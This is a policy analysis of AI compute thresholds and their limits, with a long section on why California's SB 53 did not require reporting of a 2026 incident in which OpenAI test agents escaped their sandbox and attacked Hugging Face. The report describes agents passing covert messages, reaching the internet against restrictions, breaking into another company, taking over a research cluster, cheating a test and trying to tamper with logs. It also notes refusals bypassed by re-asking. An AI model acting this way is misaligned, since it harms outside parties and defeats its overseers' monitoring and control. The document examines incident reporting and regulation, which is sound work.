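EU negotiators settled on a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in December 2023, when the best-known advanced model was OpenAI's GPT-4. Deutsch (2023), in *Here's how the EU will regulate AI tools like OpenAI's ChatGPT and GPT-4*, presented the deal as a limit on how ChatGPT's advanced model could operate. However, TechCrunch's *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time* reported Commission officials as saying that the figure was meant to capture the current generation of frontier models, but that lawmakers had not discussed whether it would apply to GPT-4 or Google's Gemini. Techzine's *EU lets AI developers determine whether to comply with strictest AI Act*, covering the same briefing, found it completely unclear whom the strictest rules were for.

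GPT-4 was probably above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that it took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and few other models of the time came close. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, says the threshold is meant to capture "the most advanced models", which it says a handful of companies develop at a cost of tens of millions of euros each. In another version of these answers, the Commission adds that it may update the threshold so that it continues to single out the most advanced models. It has not done so, although Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025. The EU's expectation was therefore wrong mostly because the threshold covered too many models.

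In October 2023, Executive Order 14110 set the American reporting threshold at 10^26 FLOP, about five times the estimate for GPT-4, with the next generation of models in mind. The figure was to apply until the Commerce Department defined better technical conditions. *The Limits of Thresholds*, a paper from the Canadian AI developer Cohere, notes that existing models were unlikely to meet the thresholds then in place. It also argues that compute is a weak guide to risk, because a model's capabilities also depend on data quality, model design and later optimisation, and the harm it can cause depends partly on where it is used.

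Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an autumn 2024 article defending compute thresholds, proposed setting one between GPT-4's compute and the compute expected for GPT-5. Developers would test every model above it for dangerous capabilities. If they found nothing alarming at the GPT-5 level, the government could raise the threshold and wait for the next generation. The plan depended on models in each generation needing similar amounts of compute, as GPT-4, Claude 3.5, Gemini 1.0 and Llama 3.1 roughly had.

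California's governor, Gavin Newsom, did not share that assumption. When he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier safety bill that also used a 10^26 threshold, in September 2024, he warned that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous as the ones it covered. A year later he signed SB 53, which used the same threshold. LawAI, a research institute that commented on California's policy, expected that any fixed threshold would by default either cover large models that turned out to be harmless or miss smaller ones that had become capable through efficiency gains, distillation or heavier use of inference compute. People had therefore raised the possibility of capable low-compute models before any of the state laws took effect, but nobody could say how soon such models would arrive or whether the leading companies would make them.

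### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote on X that people tend to overestimate the compute behind the company's models. He said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and that many took far less. The Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that his statement covered some of the models that had advanced the frontier.

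Anthropic's chief science officer published a longer essay the same day, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). In it, Kaplan released the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. According to 机器之心, the essay attributes most recent gains in capability to better algorithms and concludes that total training compute is now a much worse indicator of a model's abilities than loss. It also forecasts that, as AI makes research more productive, a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in a single training run, even if it did not limit the pace of its research. Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource in AI development, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it.

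The public debate had used quite different figures. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, published two days earlier, put the leading frontier models at roughly 10^27 FLOP. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, had been arguing since October that 10^25 was no longer the frontier. These figures and McCandlish's could all be correct if the largest models are near 10^27 and most of the others are below 10^26. But a legislator who took 10^27 as typical would have thought that leading models exceeded California's threshold by a factor of ten.

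Anthropic did not give a total for any model, name the models below the threshold, or publish an accounting method. *backslashN's Shortform*, by the pseudonymous LessWrong user backslashN (2026), notes McCandlish's clarification that the figure includes post-training and reinforcement learning, which removes the most obvious reason the figure might be misleading. How distillation is counted remains unclear, which matters here because a Claude model distilled from a much larger one could have a total of its own below 10^26.

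In a reply to backslashN, the commentator Vladimir Nesov pointed out that because the statement says "most", it is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26 FLOP, and probably Opus 5.5 as well. Nesov thinks the models below that threshold are more likely to be Opus 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly 5.0. He suggests that Opus 4.8 may have benefited from distillation from Mythos. On this reading, a model such as Opus 4.6 would fit McCandlish's description, since it came out before Mythos and was Anthropic's best at the time.

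Nesov had previously guessed that Anthropic trained the Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10^26 operations, based on some 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens for each. He now thinks 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens each more likely. That would be 27 trillion tokens, and the usual formula gives

C ≈ 6 × (450 × 10^9) × (27 × 10^12) ≈ 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

These are inferences from prices and hardware, and an informed outsider has just had to cut his estimate by three quarters. A state regulator relying on public information would have had no better way to tell whether the models were above the threshold.

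The answer depends mostly on Opus 5.5. On Anthropic's internal capability index, which combines the results of many benchmarks, it scored 177.4, just behind Fable 5.2 at 179.4 and just ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 176.4. 机器之心 cautions that Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public ones, so a one-point lead means little. Still, if Opus 5.5 was trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, one of the strongest public models falls outside California's definition of a frontier model. If Nesov is right, the models outside that definition were at the frontier in early 2026 but had fallen behind by the autumn.

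The disclosure concerns only the American threshold. Nothing in it suggests that any leading Claude model took less than 10^25 FLOP, and Anthropic's own proposal for a lower American threshold implies that they took more. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports McCandlish's view that lowering the threshold to 10^25 would bring more Claude models under regulation, and would probably affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals because it trains more efficiently. He said he could not see other companies' data, so the comparison is a guess. Anthropic has an interest in looking efficient, but it gave competitors information that laboratories normally keep secret, in support of a rule that would add to its own duties. That makes its basic claim about its own training compute easier to believe.

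### DeepSeek-V3 and R1

DeepSeek-V3 was trained with about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the main compute threshold of every rule now in force. When DeepSeek released the model in December 2024, the company's own tests showed it matching or beating OpenAI's GPT-4o on many benchmarks. DeepSeek then used reinforcement learning to turn the V3 base model into R1, a reasoning model. R1 scored 79.8 percent on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, against 79.2 percent for OpenAI's o1, and the two were also close in competitive programming.

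The extra training was cheap. DeepSeek later reported that it took about 147,000 hours on Nvidia H800 chips and cost $294,000. If the chips had run at their full 16-bit speed of 989 trillion operations per second throughout, that would come to

147,000 × 3,600 × (989 × 10^12) ≈ 5 × 10^23 FLOP,

and chips in practice do well to reach half that speed. Even on the generous figure, R1's total stays under 4 × 10^24.

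R1 came out on 20 January 2025, the day President Trump rescinded the only American reporting rule at the time, which would not have covered R1 anyway. A week later, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day, and Trump called DeepSeek a wake-up call for American industry. Italy's data protection authority moved to block DeepSeek's app at the end of January. Taiwan and Australia barred it from government systems, and South Korea suspended new downloads in February.

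Governments acted mostly out of fear that users' data would end up in China. People in Washington argued about whether export controls on chips had failed and whether DeepSeek had trained on OpenAI's outputs. Hardly anyone in power treated R1's capabilities as dangerous, which was somewhat reasonable because OpenAI had released a preview of o1 four months earlier. A few weeks after R1's release, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, a speech mentioned in Transformer's *Trump's AI executive order was inevitable*.

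The shock over cost was also somewhat exaggerated. The widely repeated figure of $5.6 million covers only V3's final training run and excludes earlier research and experiments, according to DeepSeek's technical report. But reporting thresholds apply to a model's training compute, and DeepSeek had come close to the frontier with a small fraction of 10^26 FLOP. It is the clearest public case of a near-frontier model below every main reporting threshold, but it is weak evidence that officials failed to foresee a capability.

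### Open-weight models and models on a home computer

DeepSeek's four-month lag behind OpenAI was not unusual. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average, measured by its own index of general capability. A year earlier, it had found gaps of 5 to 22 months, depending on the benchmark. The two estimates used different methods, so the gap may not have narrowed by that much.

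Some open-weight models take a lot of compute to train. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, which anyone can download, with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the EU's threshold. Models small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card are therefore a better guide than open-weight models as a whole to what exists below the thresholds. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a card costing less than $2,500 could run models as good as the best in the world 6 to 12 months earlier.

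The card's memory limits the size of such a model, and this usually keeps its training compute down too. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, for example, has about 33 billion parameters, and Alibaba trained the Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives

6 × (33 × 10^9) × (36 × 10^12) ≈ 7 × 10^24 FLOP,

which is about 70 percent of the EU's threshold and 7 percent of the American one. A developer could exceed 10^25 by training a model of this size for longer, but the American threshold would require some 500 trillion tokens.

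The lag in real use is probably longer than these measurements suggest, because Epoch AI warned that developers of small open models are more likely to optimise for particular benchmarks. The measurements also describe general ability, averaged over many tests, and predate the models that most excited officials in 2026. They do not establish that a home computer will be able to do what Mythos does within a year of its appearance. They do support a default expectation that, unless a capability is unusually hard to copy, a government that sees it in a frontier model has perhaps a year, and possibly less, before people can run a comparable model that no one had to report.

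### Biological models

Some specialised models need little compute because they learn from biological sequences and don't have to learn general knowledge or conversation. EvolutionaryScale, an American company, trained its protein model ESM3 with about 10^24 FLOP. Evo 2, a DNA model led by the Arc Institute in California, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion tokens, each a single letter of genetic code. That comes to about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a quarter of the EU's main threshold.

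In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford reported that they had used Evo 2 and its predecessor, Evo 1, to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. They fine-tuned the models on relatives of ΦX174, a well-studied phage, had them generate new genomes, and tested roughly 300 of the designs in the laboratory. Sixteen produced working viruses. Evo 1 has 7 billion parameters and was originally trained on about 300 billion tokens, which took about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, or about a thousandth of the EU's main threshold.

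The phages infect *E. coli* and are harmless to people. The developers had removed viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from the training data, and an experienced laboratory had to choose, build and test the designs. The work shows that a model far below every threshold for general-purpose models could design a working viral genome, which no general chatbot had publicly done. It does not follow that the same models could produce a human pathogen.

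American officials anticipated the risk from biological-sequence models better than any other. Executive Order 14110 set a reporting threshold for these models at 10^23 operations of training compute. ESM3 and Evo 2 each used more than ten times that amount, though Evo 1 used less. The order has since been repealed, and no American rule has replaced the threshold. The resulting gap is due mainly to the repeal, and only slightly to a failure to foresee what a small model might do.

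### Does capability still follow compute?

Among models whose compute is public, those with more compute have quite reliably been more capable. David Owen of Epoch AI tested this in 2024 with eleven families of language models spanning five orders of magnitude of compute. When he extrapolated performance to models with ten times the compute, his predictions were off by an average of 6 percentage points on a broad set of tasks and 18 points on individual tasks. A compute threshold therefore sorts models fairly well by general ability but is much worse at predicting a particular skill, such as finding flaws in software, which is what a government usually wants to know about.

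Owen's data also come from before developers relied heavily on reinforcement learning. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* describes two newer models that do not fit the pattern. A better pretraining loss normally means more or better-used compute. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's index, while o3 scored 149. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses and scored 130, 133 and 140. Loss is not the same as compute, so neither comparison directly refutes Owen. The leading companies no longer publish the numbers needed to repeat his test on current models.

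The case for thresholds does not require a tight correlation. Transformer argued only that a new danger is likely to appear *first* in a model trained with an unprecedented amount of compute, because the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute and the big companies were still scaling up. The article explicitly set aside what to do once the capability spreads to smaller models. There is also a technical reason to expect the largest runs to lead, since the benefit of many new algorithms grows with the size of the run, as Davidson (2026) notes in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*

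Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which appeared in April 2026, is probably an example of a new danger emerging in a very large training run, though this is unproven because Anthropic has not published the model's training compute. Mythos could find security flaws in software exceptionally quickly. It scored about 5.8 points above the trend of earlier Claude models on Anthropic's own index, whereas Opus 4.7, released later, was about one point above. Todd suggests in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that one explanation is an unusually large increase in training compute, a pace Anthropic might not be able to sustain. Nesov's reading of the December disclosure also supports this explanation.

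Nesov also used the Fable models to argue against backslashN's view that the disclosure was very bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring compute. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and methods discovered since are three times as efficient, Nesov replied, repeating it would still take 10^26 FLOP, and matching Fable 5.2 would take more. If those numbers are about right, the American threshold is only now ceasing to cover models at the level of mid-2026, and the next round of improvements will take them below it.

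### Which models surprised officials?

The US government reacted much more strongly to Mythos than to any low-compute model. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) called Mythos the first model to trigger panic. Two months after the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies get round that label and use the company's new models. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. According to Transformer, companies can volunteer new frontier models for government testing under the order, and if a model passes a classified threshold for cyber capability, the government gets exclusive access for up to 30 days. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) points out that the order does not compel companies to share anything.

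A compute threshold is hard to blame for this surprise, because Mythos was probably above it. Anthropic itself drew attention to the danger by withholding the model from public use. It also had a testing agreement with the Commerce Department, as did most of the other major developers, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order Reveals Accelerationists Still Rule*. Officials were still unprepared for what the model could do.

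Axios reported that by early May OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos's capabilities and Chinese laboratories were racing to catch up. OpenAI has not disclosed how much compute it used to train GPT-5.5. If it used less than 10^26 FLOP, then within weeks a model below the American threshold had the capability that caused the panic, and officials could not have learned this from a mandatory report.

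McCandlish raised the nearest thing to a known case of a dangerous capability in a model below a threshold. According to IT之家, he said that reliance on the 10^26 threshold had left the attack on Hugging Face, the site where developers share models, outside regulation.

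## Why did California's reporting law not cover the attack on Hugging Face?

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested internally escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The California office that receives incident reports said SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack. People have offered three explanations. McCandlish's is that the law relied on a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The others are that the attack did not cause the kind of harm the law covers and that it happened during an evaluation. The harm explanation is the best supported. Nobody outside OpenAI can check the compute explanation, and the attack would probably have fallen outside the law even if the models were far above the threshold.

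### The attack and its discovery

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first sign of the problem to 12 May, two months earlier. An agent in training left a note for other agents, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. On 26 May an agent reached the internet from an environment that should have had no access. An OpenAI team saw both kinds of behaviour in late May. In early July, heavy agent activity knocked out an internal server, and the company opened a security incident, repaired the server and restarted its tests. The people leading that response did not realise that agents had been using the server to leave each other messages.

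The tests measured how well models could attack software, and OpenAI ran them without the safeguards it applies to its public products. Some of the tasks may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that got stuck began looking for answers elsewhere and guessed that Hugging Face might have them. Between 10 and 13 July they broke into its servers, ran their own programs there and obtained a limited amount of private data. Nobody had told them to leave the test environment or attack another company.

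Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without OpenAI's help. On 16 July, it disclosed the attack and described more than 17,000 automated actions within hours, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, after agents had also gained control of one of the company's research clusters. The next day, its investigators connected this activity to the attack on Hugging Face, and on 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible.

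The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that an outside inquiry found that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, not the one or two that people had believed were involved. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board. Most of the attacking agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and some of those copied private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset.

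### What state officials said

On 10 August, a California Assembly committee held a hearing on the attack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told the committee that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. His remark, as reported by the San Francisco news site Mission Local, does not specify which threshold. He could have meant the severity of the event or the amount of compute used to train the models.

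The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was "no secret" that none of the frontier companies had met the law's thresholds for an incident report when it passed. Mission Local took her to mean the level of threat, but her remark makes at least as much sense if she meant compute. She also said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

The office later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is reasonable as a general rule, since AI companies suffer stolen passwords and fraudulent emails like any other business, and an emergency office has little use for a report on each. But here the AI company's own models carried out the attack, which is much closer to what the legislature said it was worried about. SB 53's findings, as AGORA reproduces them, justify incident reporting as a way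 for the government to respond when advanced capabilities emerge that may threaten the public. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the law as a way to produce evidence about AI risks for later policy. The attack produced a good deal of such evidence, but the law did not require OpenAI to give any of it to the state.

### The harm requirement

In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) compared the attack with each part of SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. Three of the four categories require actual harm, and the attack fits none of those three. The agents injured no one, and the known damage was far below the billion dollars that would count as catastrophic. Because the loss-of-control category requires a death or bodily injury, OpenAI could lose control of hundreds of agents for days without having to report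 it under that category.

KQED describes the law as covering only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. This description omits the law's fourth category, deception by the model, which does not require an injury and is the only category under which the attack could have been reportable.

In July, Arnold and Llerena thought it was arguable whether the agents had deceived OpenAI. The agents had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers, but one could also say they had simply used every available means to solve the task. Nobody outside the company yet knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

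Evidence published on 26 August makes it more likely that the agents used deception. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the outside inquiry he took part in, writes that the agents found a general way to cheat on the test within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept their cheating, including by trying to tamper with logs. This is deception in the ordinary sense. It is less certain that a test's scoring system is part of a developer's "controls or monitoring", although activity logs plausibly are.

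The deception must also show a materially greater catastrophic risk, which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest condition to meet. Most improvements in AI make an autonomous system potentially more dangerous, and a break-in that caused limited financial loss is far less serious than one that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. But OpenAI has called the attack a "warning shot" and said that current capabilities make loss-of-control incidents possible, which makes it harder for the company to argue that the attack showed no material increase in risk. Still, OpenAI did not say that harm on the scale of the legal definition had become more likely, and a court could interpret the condition either way.

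The case for a mandatory report is better than it was when Snow testified, though still not strong. If the attack did qualify, OpenAI would have had 15 days to report it after discovering it. If we count from 20 July, when the company traced the intrusion to its own tests, the report would have been due on 4 August, three weeks before the evidence of log tampering became public. Until then, the state could not see the logs that OpenAI could. This is why Arnold and Llerena object to the definition. Under it, a developer has no duty to report until it has decided whether its model deceived it and how much danger that reveals, even though a report is supposed to help the government answer those questions.

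The shorter deadlines in New York and Illinois would make no difference to an event that the shared definition leaves out.

### The exclusion for evaluations

SB 53 excludes safety evaluations only in its deception category, and only if they are designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour in question. The exclusion is therefore narrower than KQED describes when it reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

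A developer does not have to report that its model falsified records if it set up the test to find out whether the model would. This exclusion is sensible, because otherwise the developer would have to file a report every time such a test worked. OpenAI, however, was testing whether its models could exploit software inside a closed environment, and as far as Arnold and Llerena know, it had not planned for an attack on a real company. They conclude that the exclusion arguably does not apply to the attack.

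The words "designed to elicit this behavior" are hard to read as excluding whatever a model does in a hacking test with the safeguards turned off, even though one could argue that such a test invites models to break rules. Under that broader reading, a developer could avoid reporting almost anything a model did while under test, including an attack on a hospital, provided that nobody was injured.

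SB 53's release reports would not have covered the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI never planned to release it. The state might still have learned something from OpenAI's regular summaries of internal-use risk, but those do not have to describe individual events.

### Were the models below the compute threshold?

SB 53 requires incident reports only for frontier models, meaning those trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. If neither model passed that threshold, the questions about harm and deception would not matter. In its analysis of the bill, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) lists the exclusion of models below the compute threshold among several changes made to address opponents' concerns. Other changes dropped independent audits and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million.

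The evidence that the exclusion applied to this attack is weak. McCandlish said in December that California's November review of its AI laws gave the compute threshold as the reason the attack wasn't covered. The state's Government Operations Agency consulted the Office of Emergency Services on that review, so it could well reflect what Snow had meant in August. But the recommendations listed in the governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), do not mention training compute. They include state-set standards for all AI companies, independent testing and wider incident reporting, and the announcement cites dozens of recent escapes from test environments as justification. McCandlish's account of the review is therefore unconfirmed. He also cannot see other companies' data, so he is not an authority on how much compute OpenAI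 used.

OpenAI has not published how much compute it used to train either model. It describes the research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which suggests that both are above the threshold or both are below it. But "scale" might refer to the number of parameters, and models of equal size can take very different amounts of compute to train. Because both models took part in the attack, the threshold would be met if either one took more than 10^26 operations to train.

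Lowering the threshold would not have been enough to make the attack reportable. Even with the EU's threshold of 10^25, OpenAI would have had to report the attack only if it met the harm or deception conditions. Removing the injury requirement from the loss-of-control category would probably have been enough if at least one of the models was above 10^26. If both models were below it, California would have needed to lower the threshold as well.

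State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed, told Mission Local that he believed it would have covered the attack. But it had the same compute threshold as the reporting law, so if McCandlish is right about the models, it might not have covered them either.

### The same attack under EU law

The EU's rules appear to have covered the attack. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that it was reportable under the AI Act, but warn that future incidents may not be. OpenAI informed the EU's AI Office of the attack, but this does not prove that it had to, since a company may tell a regulator more than the law requires.

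The Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", in the wording quoted by act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Commission has issued a template for these reports and made clear that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing. According to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 73 serious incident reporting deployer guide*, an incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

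- death or serious damage to health;
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a violation of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious damage to property or the environment.

The EU's list of harms is easier to satisfy than California's because it does not require 50 casualties or a billion dollars of damage. A break-in that exposes private data might count as a violation of fundamental rights or as damage to property. But the EU definition still depends on harm. When an OpenAI agent first reached the internet on 26 May, six weeks before the attack, it apparently caused none of the listed harms, so the EU might not have heard about the escape.

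The type of model could also matter, because the Act covers a company's internal use of a model only in certain circumstances. GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the attack makes it easier to argue that the attack had to be reported. If only a research prototype had carried out the attack, the Act might not have covered that model.

### How the facts became public

The public knows about the attack because Hugging Face disclosed it and OpenAI then chose to explain its part. A mandatory report to California might have told the public nothing, because SB 53, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, exempts incident reports and summaries of internal-use risk from the state's public records law. Officials can pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but must strongly consider the risks to trade secrets and security before doing so. Arnold and Llerena write that existing laws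 require incident reports to include little more than the date and a brief summary.

OpenAI's voluntary account was far more detailed. It included facts that reflect badly on the company, such as the warning signs in late May. OpenAI also admitted that it had not used its system for monitoring models' reasoning in these tests, and that the current version of that system would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the break-in. A company has little reason to invent such failings, so these parts of the account are fairly credible, but the account may still be incomplete.

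OpenAI also let outsiders examine the attack. METR, which evaluates frontier models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, provided three investigators, who spent six days on OpenAI's premises. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), covers 26 June to 13 July, but they concentrated on the last week. However, Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. The investigators say that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions.

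The subjects they agreed to leave out are a more serious limitation. According to Mission Local, they did not investigate how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, how far its security failures extended, or how well it had investigated and fixed them. The period they covered also began 45 days after the first message between agents and about a month after an OpenAI team noticed something wrong. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, praised their work but said it was still unclear what OpenAI knew and when.

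If California had required a report within 15 days whenever a model gained internet access that its developer had tried to block, a report on the escape of 26 May would have been due around 10 June, a month before the attack on Hugging Face began. Such a rule would have helped only if the team that noticed the behaviour had recognised it as reportable, and OpenAI says that the people who led the July response were not made aware of its significance.

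Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their agents had also gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems, and Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover those cases either. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May, in which agents hijacked a German website. Nobody knows how many more incidents there have been, and KQED pointed out in July that silence from other developers, including Google DeepMind and xAI, did not mean their models had never escaped.

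California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation into the attack, and CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that he has subpoenaed OpenAI. A subpoena is a legal demand for evidence, so it could cover matters that OpenAI kept out of the voluntary inquiry. But Bonta could use it only because the attack was already public.

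### Requests to change the law

On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called on governments to make AI companies disclose attacks by their agents. On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had supported only after Newsom signed it. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI wants the law to apply to frontier models during training and evaluation. Developers would have to monitor those models for serious incidents, which OpenAI defines as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

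That definition describes the break-in at Hugging Face well, and it does not require injury or proof of deception. It would not obviously cover the agents' earlier secret message board or their later takeover of a research cluster, because both happened inside OpenAI's own network and so involved no third party's controls. The proposal also keeps the term "frontier model". If OpenAI means the legal term, a model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP would still be exempt. The request would then also suggest that OpenAI considers the models in the attack to be above the threshold, since the amendment would not otherwise cover them. However, the company may have been using the term loosely.

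OpenAI's rivals might bear much of the cost. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, quotes Darren Kimura, the head of a company that sells AI control systems, who thinks the added expense could protect established developers from newer ones. OpenAI had made a similar argument against state regulation a year earlier, telling Newsom that young companies often could not absorb such costs. Kimura accepts that the safeguards may be necessary anyway. The objection would also be much weaker if California applied the new duties only to companies above its $500 million revenue threshold. Calvin, who had criticised OpenAI's conduct over SB 53, welcomed the request because the idea that a model can be dangerous before its release is still new to many policymakers.

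The request came in the last days of California's legislative session. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that Newsom told state agencies in September to draw up new safety rules. That order led to the November review, which called for wider incident reporting. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January 2027.

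## What harm can follow when a capability takes governments by surprise?

A government that learns late about a dangerous AI capability has less time to prepare for it, and most preparations take months or years. Software companies have to write fixes, and their customers have to install them. Hospitals and power companies have to replace old equipment, usually out of next year's budget. Laws can take even longer. California's incoming governor has promised to act on AI legislation in January 2027, six months after the attack on Hugging Face, and any new duty will take effect later than that.

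A simple sum shows what the delay costs. Suppose criminals can obtain a capability W months after it first appears, officials notice it after N months, and defences take another D months to build. The public then goes unprotected for

N + D − W

months, or not at all if the result is negative. If W is 9 and D is 12, a government that notices at once leaves a gap of three months. One that notices six months late leaves a gap of nine. The capability is the same in both cases, but surprise has tripled the period of danger.

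If the capability first appears in an open-weight model, W is zero. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that a developer who releases weights permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. Users can also remove the model's safeguards. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can still add a filter or switch the model off, even if the capability is discovered late.

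### How efficiency spreads old capabilities and produces new ones

The money needed to reach a given level of AI performance keeps falling. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe this with the formula

p = f_a(f_h(i))

where i is the money a developer spends on training compute, f_h converts that money into operations, and f_a converts the operations into performance, p. Cheaper chips raise f_h and better algorithms raise f_a. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

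The computing power that a dollar buys doubles about every two years, according to a figure that Pilz and colleagues cite. If better algorithms also cut the number of operations needed for training by a factor of three each year, the total cost falls by a factor of about 4.2 a year. A capability that costs $100 million to train would then cost about $1.3 million three years later.

This has two consequences. The *access effect* is that more people can afford any given level of performance. The *performance effect* is that everyone gets more for the same money, including the biggest spenders. Pilz and colleagues illustrate both with a large developer, a medium-sized one and an individual. The large developer reaches a new capability first, then the medium-sized one, and eventually the individual, by which time the large developer is far ahead. Governments therefore face new capabilities at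 the largest developers while older ones spread to more people. Because of the performance effect, a company that trains every model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP also gets a better model each year without ever crossing California's threshold.

The basic version of the model assumes that developers spend a constant amount, share the same methods and use only models they have trained themselves. In reality, the leaders' spending has grown and they keep their best methods secret, which widens their lead. Releasing or stealing a model's weights narrows it, because others get the capability without paying for the training. Specialised models are another exception. Training AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, took about 10^20 FLOP, roughly a thousandth of what GPT-3 took in the same year.

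Pilz and colleagues argue that leading developers could use their stronger models for defence, for instance by finding software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. This works less well where extra performance stops being useful, since smaller developers then catch up. It may also fail where attack is inherently easier than defence. For example, a very good protein model might not lead to a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a weaker model.

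### The adaptation period

Pilz and colleagues are most concerned with the "critical period" between a leading developer's discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to people who would misuse it. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), calls much the same interval an adaptation buffer. During this time, a government can see what criminals will soon be able to do and prepare.

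Toner argued against trying to keep dangerous models out of the wrong hands indefinitely. A government can follow the most advanced AI by watching the few companies with enormous computing clusters, but to stop anyone from getting help with smallpox, it has to restrict a fixed capability that gets cheaper every year. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium each year, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large plot of land. Controls would become more intrusive and less effective.

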